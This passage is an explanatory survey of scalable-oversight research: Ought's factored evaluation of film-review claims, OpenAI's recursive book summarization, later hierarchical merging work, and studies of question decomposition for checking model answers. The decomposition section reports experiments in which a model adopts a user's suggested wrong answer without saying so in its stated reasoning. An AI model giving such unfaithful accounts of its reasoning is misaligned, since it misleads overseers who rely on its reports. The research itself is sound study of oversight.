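- At depth 2 the claim rested on subclaims, and the subclaims rested on quotations. Each judge saw one step. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true.

At least four judges gave each step a probability without ever seeing the review. Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers and passed the step if that number was above a chosen threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any higher threshold. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

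Of 51 trees, 49 had enough judgments to analyze, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on them, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. In the table, accuracy is the share of all claims that the procedure classified correctly, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that it accepted.

| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
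|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

(The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they seem to include the two that Ought meant to leave out.)

Ought cared most about precision, since accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. After seeing the data, it chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%, which makes the results look better than they should. At depth 0, for example, the judges knew nothing about the films. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess they got 20 of 51 right. The fitted settings still gave an accuracy of 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 from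 rejecting every claim.

Other settings gave much worse results on the same depth-2 judgments. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 0.59 and precision 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55, no better than the fitted score of judges who had seen no evidence. The best depth-2 settings used the first percentile, which for a handful of answers is almost exactly the lowest, so each step depended on its most skeptical judge. That helped because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false. But it is an odd rule, because an extra judge can lower the lowest answer but never raise it, so the same step becomes easier to reject as more people judge it.

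Judges who saw a single step could sometimes tell when it was bad. When each step's score was the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine of the false claims had at least one step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the true claims.

It is less clear that splitting the reasoning contributed to the improvement. Going from depth 0 to depth 1 gave judges some evidence, which would be expected to help. Ought divided the reasoning among several people only at depth 2, where the procedure accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths differ. Some of the depth-2 judges could also read more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

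The choice of claims limits the results further. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said they had picked up extra context.

### The high-school activists

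One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film turns into one about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but "kids" and "brats" describe teenagers just as well.

Ought describes the general pattern with two probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then

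P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who has only q reasons correctly in finding the claim fairly likely. The problem is that the judge can't see anything else.

The opposing expert had read the review and knew the claim was wrong, but could quote only about 200 characters of it in reply. Several remarks in the review showed that the activists were too old for high school, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but these were hard to condense into a short quotation. Ought found that 300 characters would have been enough in some other trees. In the worst cases, the context that corrected a misleading quotation was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

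A larger tree might well have dealt with this. In it, the opposing expert could have countered that the activists are adults and supported this with its own quotations. Other judges could then have checked the counterclaim, and the first judge would have needed only their verdict. Ought proposed such rebuttals for future experiments, but they depend on someone who has read everything and knows which counterclaim to make. In AI oversight, another model would have this role, but it could not fill it in what researchers call an obfuscated argument, where even the honest side cannot locate the flaw.

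### Participants' mistakes and small trees

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. By its count, nine false claims then passed and twelve true ones failed. (The published accuracy of 0.59 implies that only eight false claims passed.) Ought listed each tree under every reason that seemed to have contributed to the error, so the numbers below overlap. The last column is based on the remedies Ought suggested.

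| Error | Reason | Trees | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passed | Judges missed that key evidence was absent | 8 | Judges, and the quotation-only rebuttals |
| False claim passed | The step was too complex | 8 | Small trees, and judges' lack of practice |
| False claim passed | Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 | Judges, and the quotation-only rebuttals |
| False claim passed | The claim was not necessarily false | 3 | The expert who wrote it |
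| False claim passed | Badly chosen rebuttals | 2 | The opposing expert |
| True claim failed | Evidence too indirect for a small tree | 6 | Small trees |
| True claim failed | The claim was not clearly true | 5 | The expert who wrote it |
| True claim failed | The tree gave unclear evidence | 3 | The expert who built it |
| True claim failed | A poorly defined claim | 3 | The expert who built it |
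| True claim failed | Subclaims that were too specific | 3 | The expert who built it |

The clearest problem with small trees is that they handle indirect evidence poorly. A paragraph in one review described a film's heroine being stuck in traffic, looking after an old racist in a nursing home and having a stranger in a bar spoil the book she was reading. The whole paragraph leaves a good impression of the film, but the reviewer doesn't call it good in any single sentence, so there is nothing short to quote.

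Ought's list of trees gives a rough idea of why the twelve true claims failed. For five of them, the only listed reason was that the experts made mistakes or unclear claims. For one, it was tree size. Five had both problems, and the last does not appear under any of the common reasons. Overly complex steps contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed, but always along with another problem. Larger trees alone would therefore have fixed few of these errors for certain, and better-trained participants would have fixed more of the true claims that failed.

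Some errors came more from how the pieces fitted together. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and in fact the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert could not point to it with a quotation, because a review contains no passage about what is missing from a later argument about it.

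Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. This is hard because the procedure rejects a claim if any one step is weak. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and the procedure accepted 42% of the true claims. If each step of a true claim passed independently and with the same probability, that probability would be about 81%. With the same amount of branching, a depth-5 tree has about 150 steps. At 81% per step, the procedure would accept almost no true claims, and keeping recall at 42% would require each step to pass about 99.4% of the time. Splitting claims into smaller steps should make each step easier to judge, but the steps would have to become easier very quickly as the tree deepened.

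### What would count against the hypothesis

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before trying trees of that size, so people could still disagree about what the trials had shown. It went on to build Elicit, a research and forecasting tool.

Critics thought the outcome was predictable from ordinary working life. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, but they do it by constantly explaining their parts to each other, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a change to the software. If a hundred people replaced them, each spending a tenth of the time and knowing only their own part, the project would fail.

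Defenders of factored cognition reply that experiments with small trees of people cannot refute it, because the proposal relies on far larger trees. If each worker splits a question into two subquestions, a hundred levels of splitting require about 10³⁰ workers. Work on that scale might look like a systematic search and little like one person's reasoning, so nobody should expect a few dozen volunteers with ten minutes each to solve hard problems. The designers of an AI system also need to work out a good procedure only once, whereas every new group of people has to learn it.

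In its first presentation of the project, Ought pointed out that a tree of questions and answers can carry out any algorithm, which makes the hypothesis even harder to refute. If a tree fails, it is because people working in short turns did not come up with the necessary steps, not because those steps were impossible. A defender can always say that a bigger tree or a better strategy would have found them.

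The defenders are right that the relay and the film reviews do not refute the hypothesis. But if small experiments are weak evidence about enormous trees, that applies to their successes as well as their failures. The appeal to size also overlooks how iterated amplification is supposed to start. Its key assumption is that, in a single step, an overseer with a few helpers does better than one helper alone, which a small experiment can test. Practiced people could judge claims at depths 1, 2 and 3, with the same amount of text for every judge and thresholds fixed in advance. If accuracy stayed flat or fell as the trees grew, across several kinds of task, that would be evidence against amplification working in its early rounds, when the helpers are no more capable than people.

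Oracles can test the hypothesis without an enormous tree. Suppose someone who knows the whole problem correctly answers every subquestion a participant asks, and the participant still cannot answer the main question. A larger subtree would not have helped, because it could not have given better answers to those subquestions. The participant may have asked the wrong ones, but this explanation becomes less likely as more skilled people try and fail. The tasks would need to be ones that a single person can manage given enough time, such as exercises halfway through a mathematics textbook, which normally require concepts from the earlier chapters and which Ought named as a challenge in 2018. Ought used oracles mainly to save time, and its progress reports give no success rates for questions that people answered with their help.

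## Summarizing whole books with human feedback

Ought's volunteers found it hard to invent a way to divide each question. A book is much easier to divide, because you can cut it into passages, summarize each passage and then summarize the summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used this procedure to train versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. This is the largest published training run built on iterated amplification. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had led the 2018 papers on amplification and recursive reward modeling respectively, managed the team.

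Book summaries are a good test of scalable oversight because people can judge them, but only slowly. OpenAI's labelers, the people it paid to give feedback, took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, which is too slow for collecting tens of thousands of training examples. But anyone who has read a book can judge a summary of it, so the team could check afterward how well the training had worked.

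### The tree for one book

A fixed program cuts the text into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), preferably at chapter boundaries or other breaks. These passages are the leaf tasks. The model summarizes each one, the program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the same model summarizes the result. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (roughly 1,500 words), while the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

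The table shows the tree for a typical book, with the final summary at the top.

| Height | What the model summarizes | Number of tasks | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The summaries from height 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |

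Wu and colleagues don't say how many tasks there are at height 2, but 20 summaries in groups of up to 8 would make about three. The 200 passages total about 120,000 tokens, so the book is more than 300 times as long as its final summary.

The tree of summaries is smaller for a play such as *Romeo and Juliet*. According to Dynamically Typed's short post *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one 116-word summary.

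A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the model's input also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. When it summarizes pages 5 and 6, for example, the input can include the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. This gives each worker more context than the strictest version of factored cognition allows, but only about what has already happened in the story.

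### Feedback from people who had not read the book

Training had two stages. First, labelers wrote summaries, and the model learned to imitate them. Then labelers compared pairs of the model's summaries of the same text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning trained the main model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the model trained by imitation.

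Comparing summaries took labelers about a third as long as writing them, and after the first several thousand examples, comparisons were also more useful. In a test on leaf tasks with a smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 written summaries.

At the higher levels, labelers read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book. This is the project's version of an amplification step, because the model's earlier work lets a person give feedback on a task that would otherwise take all day. The team estimates that reading and summarizing a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks, so in the time labelers spent producing about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

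The saving depends on labeling only a sample of the tasks. A labeler needs about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Doing this for all 200 passages in a book would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and writing a summary. Training can use a sample of tasks from many books because what the model learns from one passage carries over to others. Sampling would not save time for someone who needed to be sure that one particular summary was right.

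Labelers also had to judge each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. If a leaf summary named the wrong murderer and the summary above it repeated the name, a labeler following the instructions would mark the higher summary as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to use the lower summaries as an aid and let labelers and the model go back to the book when something looked confusing or contradictory. The model's short context ruled this out, and consulting the book would also have made the labelers' work harder.

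### Forty new books

For the final evaluation, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, because these books were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the models' summaries.

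The team tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. More than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Over 15% scored 5. On average, the models' summaries were far worse than the labelers'. Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitation alone for the large model and somewhat better for the small one.

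One summary that scored 2 got the plot of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* badly wrong. In the novel, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost, but in the summary, her best friend, Mo, dies in the crash and later attends a wedding. Labelers listed confusion between characters first among the models' problems. They also found that many summaries missed the essence of the story. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

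Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and five of these were among the seven books with the highest-rated model summaries. Six books are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because nonfiction often states its main points directly, whereas a reader of a novel has to infer them from events that may be chapters apart.

The large models also beat earlier systems on BookSum, an existing collection of books and reference summaries, by 3 to 4 points on a measure of word overlap. GPT-3 may have seen some of those books in training, so the 40 new ones are the better test. Neither test shows how much quality the recursive method loses. Measuring that would require comparing it with a model trained directly to summarize whole books, which the team thought was infeasible with the methods it had.

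### More feedback higher in the tree did not help

The team trained on the easiest parts of the tree first. It began with the opening passages of each book and then added the task that combines them. These make up the "first subtree", which covers about the first 6% of an average book. The team sampled tasks from the full tree only once the model did well enough on this subtree.

The extra feedback brought no clear improvement. In the ratings of the 40 books, a large model trained only on the first subtree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had already noticed this decline in the ratings of individual tasks and used the earlier model for its other results.

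Feedback on the opening of a book can teach a model to summarize the whole book, which is encouraging. But the result is weak evidence for iterated amplification, which needs each round to improve on the last. The first subtree includes one amplification step, and the steps beyond it produced no detectable improvement in the evaluation.

In an appendix on what they call the "mysteries" of full-tree training, Wu and colleagues consider several explanations:

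- They had barely tuned the training settings of the large models, because each run was so expensive.
- The summaries that labelers had to read got worse higher in the tree. Labelers agreed less often when those summaries were less coherent, so feedback on the higher tasks was less reliable.
- Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, which make up roughly 90% of the tree. The best full-tree model did get worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones.
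- There may have been a bug in the training code, or the last run may simply have been unlucky.

None of these fully explains the decline. Too few leaf tasks should have hurt performance at the lower levels and helped it at the higher ones, but the last model scored worse at every level. The imitation model and the reward model had not deteriorated much on the lower tasks, so the team suspected a problem with the reinforcement learning itself.

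The recursive design creates another difficulty. Whenever the model changes, it writes different leaf summaries, so the tasks above them no longer look like the ones it trained on. The 2018 puzzle experiments had a similar problem, but reliable lookups kept correcting the simplest answers. Book summarization has no equivalent lookup for deciding which events in a chapter matter.

Errors also accumulated from level to level. Labelers rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries at any single level. This was partly because they gave credit at each level for faithfully summarizing the text below, even if that text was wrong, while the readers of the 40 books compared the final summary with the book.

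### What a single passage leaves out

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". The model at the next level up would have had little basis for correcting this, since the novel is full of marriage proposals.

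Mystery novels are harder still. A detail that seems trivial in the second chapter may turn out to be the vital clue in the twentieth, and the leaf summary has probably dropped it. The model uses earlier summaries to help with later passages, but unlike a human reader, who can turn back, it doesn't revisit early passages once the ending reveals which details mattered.

Wu and colleagues thought that a model that learned how to split the task, instead of following a fixed program, might avoid some of these mistakes. It could ask what the character wanted her hand for, or whether anyone had handled the murder weapon earlier. They were less hopeful about a love or resentment that builds up through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, though together they form a major theme of the book, and the model would need some sign of the theme before it could ask about it.

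A small experiment suggests that telling the model what to look for makes a large difference. The team checked whether the final summaries contained the answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts. Ordinary summaries contained the correct answer to 10 of them. When the model saw the question at every step of the tree, the number rose to 29. This required summarizing the whole text again for each question, and it only helps someone who already knows what to ask.

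The models sometimes filled gaps with knowledge from their earlier training. When the team gave one of them a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A model that seems to understand a passage of a famous book may partly be using what it learned about the book in training. That knowledge can also cause errors. For example, a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

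The tree of summaries makes some errors easier to trace. If a summary wrongly mentions a marriage proposal, you can follow the claim down to the original passage and see that it was about a dance. You can also find the level at which an event disappeared, but only if you already know that it happened.

### How much of amplification the project tested

In full iterated amplification, the overseer chooses the subquestions. Here a program divided the book at every step, and the model only learned to summarize. This was a sensible simplification for this task, and the same program works on a book of any length. But the experiment did not test whether a person or a model can find good subquestions when there is no obvious way to divide the work.

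The project also left out distillation. Its model never learned to summarize a whole book in a single step, so each new book takes more than 200 steps. In the terms of the 2018 paper, the model was closer to the imitation overseer H′ than to X. Distillation would have required a model with a very large context window, and it would not have saved much computation because most of the computation goes into reading the passages.

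Within those limits, the project showed that people can train a model on a task with too much text for them to read. It also replaced the hand-written overseer of 2018 with human judgments. OpenAI called it "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques" and then studied other ways of helping human evaluators, beginning with AI-written critiques.

### Merging summaries without the training

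Other researchers soon used the tree without the human feedback. By 2023, an ordinary chat model could summarize a passage or merge several summaries from a written instruction, with no special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this approach, which they call hierarchical merging, with incremental updating, in which a model reads the book one chunk at a time and revises a single running summary. Both methods were already available in LangChain, a popular software library.

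The team used GPT-4 to summarize 100 recently published books both ways. Annotators marked 840 confusing spots in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Merging gives the model a simpler job at each step, whereas in updating it must decide what to add, what to drop and how to reorganize the summary. Annotators preferred the incremental summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons, but preferred the merged ones overall, by 54% to 44%.

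Longer context soon removed much of the difference. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2, an Anthropic model, wrote incremental summaries in which about 79% of sentences were free of coherence errors, compared with 91% for merging. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, incremental updating also reached 91%, while merging stayed at about 90%. These scores measure only whether a summary makes sense to someone who hasn't read the book, so they did not reflect that Claude 2, using the larger chunks, left out the entire first generation of one family saga.

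Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared merging with reading a book in one pass. They tested Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models with a context window of 128,000 tokens, on 194 books published after 2022. The table gives results for the larger model. The first score combines the share of facts in a professional summary that appear in the model's summary with the share of the model's facts that appear in the professional one. The last two columns come from a manual check of the claims in summaries of a single novel.

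| Method | Agreement with professional summaries | Claims the book supports | Claims the book contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 35.2 | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging | 42.2 | 59.1% | 27.3% |
| Merging with key sentences from the book | 45.6 | 72.7% | 18.2% |

Merging helped the model find the important events but did not make it more accurate. The one-pass method was at a disadvantage because the average book was slightly too long for the context window, so the researchers had to cut off the excess. The best method gave the model key sentences from the book alongside the summaries it was merging. This is close to what Wu and colleagues wanted to do in 2021, and the result suggests their model lost accuracy partly because its higher levels never received the book's text. A check on one novel can't establish how large the effect is.

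Whether splitting helps also depends on how badly a model copes with long texts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the share of an ideal score that a split system keeps as

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_combining × ρ_workers.

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every worker and the final combining step were perfect. The second accounts for mistakes in combining the pieces, and the third for the workers' mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the system gets about 73% of the ideal score. Missing the theme that builds up through minor details lowers the first factor, because even perfect chapter summaries would leave it out if they had to be short.

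Splitting a text is worthwhile when a model that reads it all at once would lose more than splitting does. In tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, Xu and colleagues found that splitting improved summaries by GPT-4o and other models of its generation. Splitting did badly when the task was to infer characters from dialogue, which requires connecting clues from all over the text. As models get better at reading long texts, splitting should help with fewer tasks.

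### Reading the whole book

By 2026, leading models could take in most novels at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can read a million tokens, wrote from the full text of 25 classics with summaries that the same models wrote from memory. The models that judged the summaries usually rated those from the full text as more complete. The exceptions included *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is nearly half a million words long, so a model does not always make good use of a whole book even when it fits in the context window.

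*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic problem, which is that models' summaries overemphasize the ends of novels compared with Wikipedia's plot summaries. The researchers had nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, summarize 150 novels, and matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Summarizing a book as a tree makes it harder to neglect a large part of it, because every passage gets its own summary. Even so, labelers in 2021 found that the recursive model favored the beginnings of books.

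Neither of these 2026 experiments included merged summaries, so they do not show whether merging would have improved on one-pass reading with the same models. Some newer evidence comes from a related task. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tests two ways of finding relevant passages for multiple-choice questions about 60 novels, only the first of which uses the text's hierarchical structure. The first led to correct answers 55.7% of the time and the second 56.8%, effectively a tie, and both did worse than frontier models that had read the whole book. The retrieval systems were much cheaper to run because they passed on less than 1% of each novel.

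Recursive merging has become a practical tool for particular situations, such as when a text exceeds a model's context window. A typical case is *CourtPressGER* (2025), a dataset for turning German court decisions into press releases. Models with large context windows read each decision whole, while smaller models use merging when a decision is too long for them. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) likewise uses merging and incremental updating for books that exceed the context window. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) uses a summary of chunk summaries as one component of a system that searches a novel for relevant passages.

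More elaborate pipelines can still improve on simpler ones. Kim and Kim (2025) built *NexusSum*, which uses models to rewrite dialogue as description and then summarize books and scripts in stages. They report scores up to 30% higher than those of earlier systems on a measure of similarity to reference summaries. None of these later systems uses the tree to collect human feedback. They split the text because a model cannot read it all or reads it poorly, while Wu and colleagues also split it because a labeler could not read it all.

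### Who checks the summary now

Longer context windows do not reduce the time people need to read a book. Ou and Lapata checked only one novel by hand because hiring people to read more would have cost too much. They cite an earlier project that paid $200 to $250 per book for about ten hours of checking, not counting reading time.

Researchers therefore often have models do the checking, and many split the work into pieces. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) gives a model an excerpt from a novel and has it classify each sentence of a summary as faithful or as one of several kinds of error. Hicke and colleagues had a model match summary sentences to one chapter at a time, because they worried that a model reading the whole novel would make the same long-context mistakes they were studying. The model Hicke's team chose scored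 80 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken matches, tested on four novels that experts had matched by hand.

*LongNovel* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting false statements in summaries of texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. One of the methods it tests divides a summary into short segments and pairs each with the most relevant part of the novel. A model then scores how well they agree, and the summary passes only if every segment does. This resembles Ought's rule for arguments about film reviews, where a single weak step was enough to reject a claim. The method can catch a wrong name or an invented event. But if a summary of Obama's memoir leaves out his presidency, every segment can still pass because none is wrong. To catch the omission, the checker needs a separate list of what matters in the book, and a person or model has to read the whole book to write that list.

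## Whether splitting a question makes a language model's answer easier to check

Splitting an answer into steps can make it "easier to check" in several senses. The steps shown may be the ones that produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. A person may be able to judge each step. Or a person who judges every step may reach the right verdict on the whole answer, which is what oversight requires.

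Suppose a model recommends a drug and gives five simple facts in its favor. A doctor can confirm all five, but if the model chose the drug because the patient had mentioned it, the facts don't explain the choice. If the list omits a dangerous interaction with another medicine, the doctor may approve a bad recommendation even if the model did rely on those facts.

### One recipe from question to answer

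In Ought's film-review experiment, people had to do the splitting and the judging. By 2022, language models could do more of this work. Ought (2022) released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool for writing programs that call a language model many times and for inspecting every call afterward. Ought calls these programs "recipes" when they describe how to break down a task.

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) demonstrates a recipe on the question of how creatine affects cognition. The recipe first prompts GPT-3 for two to five subquestions that make sense without the original question. GPT-3 produced five, covering what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and its benefits and side effects for cognition. GPT-3 then answers each subquestion in a separate call. Finally, GPT-3 is given the five questions and answers,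 followed by the original question, and prompted to answer it using this background where it helps.

Without subquestions, GPT-3's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of subquestions, the answer was that the evidence is mixed, because some studies found better memory and reaction time and others found no significant effect. With two layers, the answer was that the effect is inconclusive. One layer takes seven calls to the model, and two layers take 37 if every question splits into five subquestions.

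ICE displays these calls as a tree, called a trace, and a user can open any call to read its exact input and output. The trace shows that the one-layer answer closely follows the answer to a single subquestion, "How does creatine affect cognition?", which is the original question reworded. The trace also contains a conflicting subanswer, an unqualified claim that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults, which the final answer does not reflect.

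A reader can find all this in a few minutes, but can't tell from the trace which subanswer is true, because no step looked up a study. The trace also doesn't prove that GPT-3 relied on the subanswers, since the last prompt didn't require it to use them.

The *Primer* also has recipes in which the model does the checking. In one arithmetic problem, the correct answer was six cookies per person. GPT-3 gave that answer a 7% chance of being correct when shown only the answer, and 32% when also shown the working. A checker that accepted only answers rated above 50% would still have rejected it.

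### Finding the faulty step

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used traces to improve recipes for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. One recipe's task was to determine from reports of medical trials whether each trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The original version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and had a GPT-3 model answer from it.

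For 14 of 48 trials, this version was wrong about whether there was a placebo. The traces showed that all 14 had used one and that the recipe had missed the clearest passage about it. In ten of these trials the recipe found no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it found a partial mention from which the model drew the wrong conclusion.

The team wrote a new recipe with two branches, one that examined each group of patients in the trial and one that questioned the model about every paragraph. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and the share of correct placebo descriptions rose from 25% to 65% on 20 trials. The new traces then revealed that the patient-group branch had contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo, it also decided that patients might have known which treatment they were getting, and so it gave no clear answer. The accuracy score alone would have hidden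 this. (A simple keyword search reached 94% on whether there was a placebo, but got only 10% of the descriptions right.)

Traces also let developers test one step by replacing it. Another recipe reported how many patients had followed their assigned treatment. In 51 cases it wrongly reported that the paper didn't mention this, each time because it had chosen the wrong paragraph. When the team supplied the right paragraphs without changing the rest of the recipe, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%.

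These case studies show that people can judge individual steps well enough to find a fault. But Reppert and colleagues were the developers and always had the correct answer, so they knew which outputs were wrong before they opened a trace. An overseer of a task that nobody can grade would first have to notice that an output was wrong.

### Whether the model used its own steps

A trace is less useful if the model would have given the same answer without the steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested for this at Anthropic. They compared three ways of having a model reason before it answers a multiple-choice question:

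- In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in the same text, so it can see the original question throughout.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions and then answers each in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It can use earlier answers to write further subquestions. A last call gives the model the original question and all the subanswers.

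One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With both kinds of decomposition, the model asked when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

The team gave a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 300 questions from each of four datasets. To see how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite everything after it, and checked whether the final answer changed.

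In another test, the team tried to sway the model by having the user say they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. The team never saw the model mention such a hint in its reasoning, so if it adopted the wrong answer because of the hint, its stated reasoning could not have been the whole explanation.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
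|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful of the reasoning methods on all three tests, but also the least accurate. The model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples and answered without any reasoning. Factored decomposition improved on that score by only about a third as much as chain of thought did.

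Writing subquestions made the model much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, even in a single context, but it did not make the model less likely to follow the user's suggestion. Chain-of-thought decomposition lost more accuracy to the suggestion than chain of thought did, and both lost more than the model lost when it gave no reasoning (16.6 points). Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the loss to 9.2 points, probably because a call that sees only "When was Paramore formed?" has no suggestion to follow. The remaining loss may have occurred because the model could still follow the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions or chose the final answer.

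A further test found little difference between the methods. When the correct choice in every worked example was "A", accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and by 2.8 with chain-of-thought decomposition. It rose by 2.1 points with factored decomposition, an increase the team attributed to chance.

A perfectly faithful model would not score 100% on the inserted-mistake test. Changing The Shins' date from 1996 to 1998 is a mistake, but the band still came before Paramore, so the answer should not change. The test also counts against a model that notices the mistake and corrects it. The test measures whether the answer follows the written record. An auditor wants that even when the record is wrong, because correcting the record would then correct the answer.

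Radhakrishnan and colleagues also read samples of the reasoning. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without giving a reason.

These results come from older models. The 2023 model wrote a short explanation because its prompt asked for one, whereas developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. That training could change how much a model depends on its written steps and how much accuracy it loses in separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know how further training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, though they hoped it could produce methods that achieved both. They also did not test whether people could judge the steps.

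### Programmers repairing a model's code

The most favorable evidence from people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They asked 30 Python programmers to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Each of the 30 programs failed at least one test. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medalists from national or international olympiads, and the other 19 were less skilled.

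The programmers saw either the original program or a version that a model had divided into small functions, each with a description of its subtask. The team checked that both versions behaved the same way on the test cases, since the model might have fixed the program while dividing it.

| Programmers | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, divided program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
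| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

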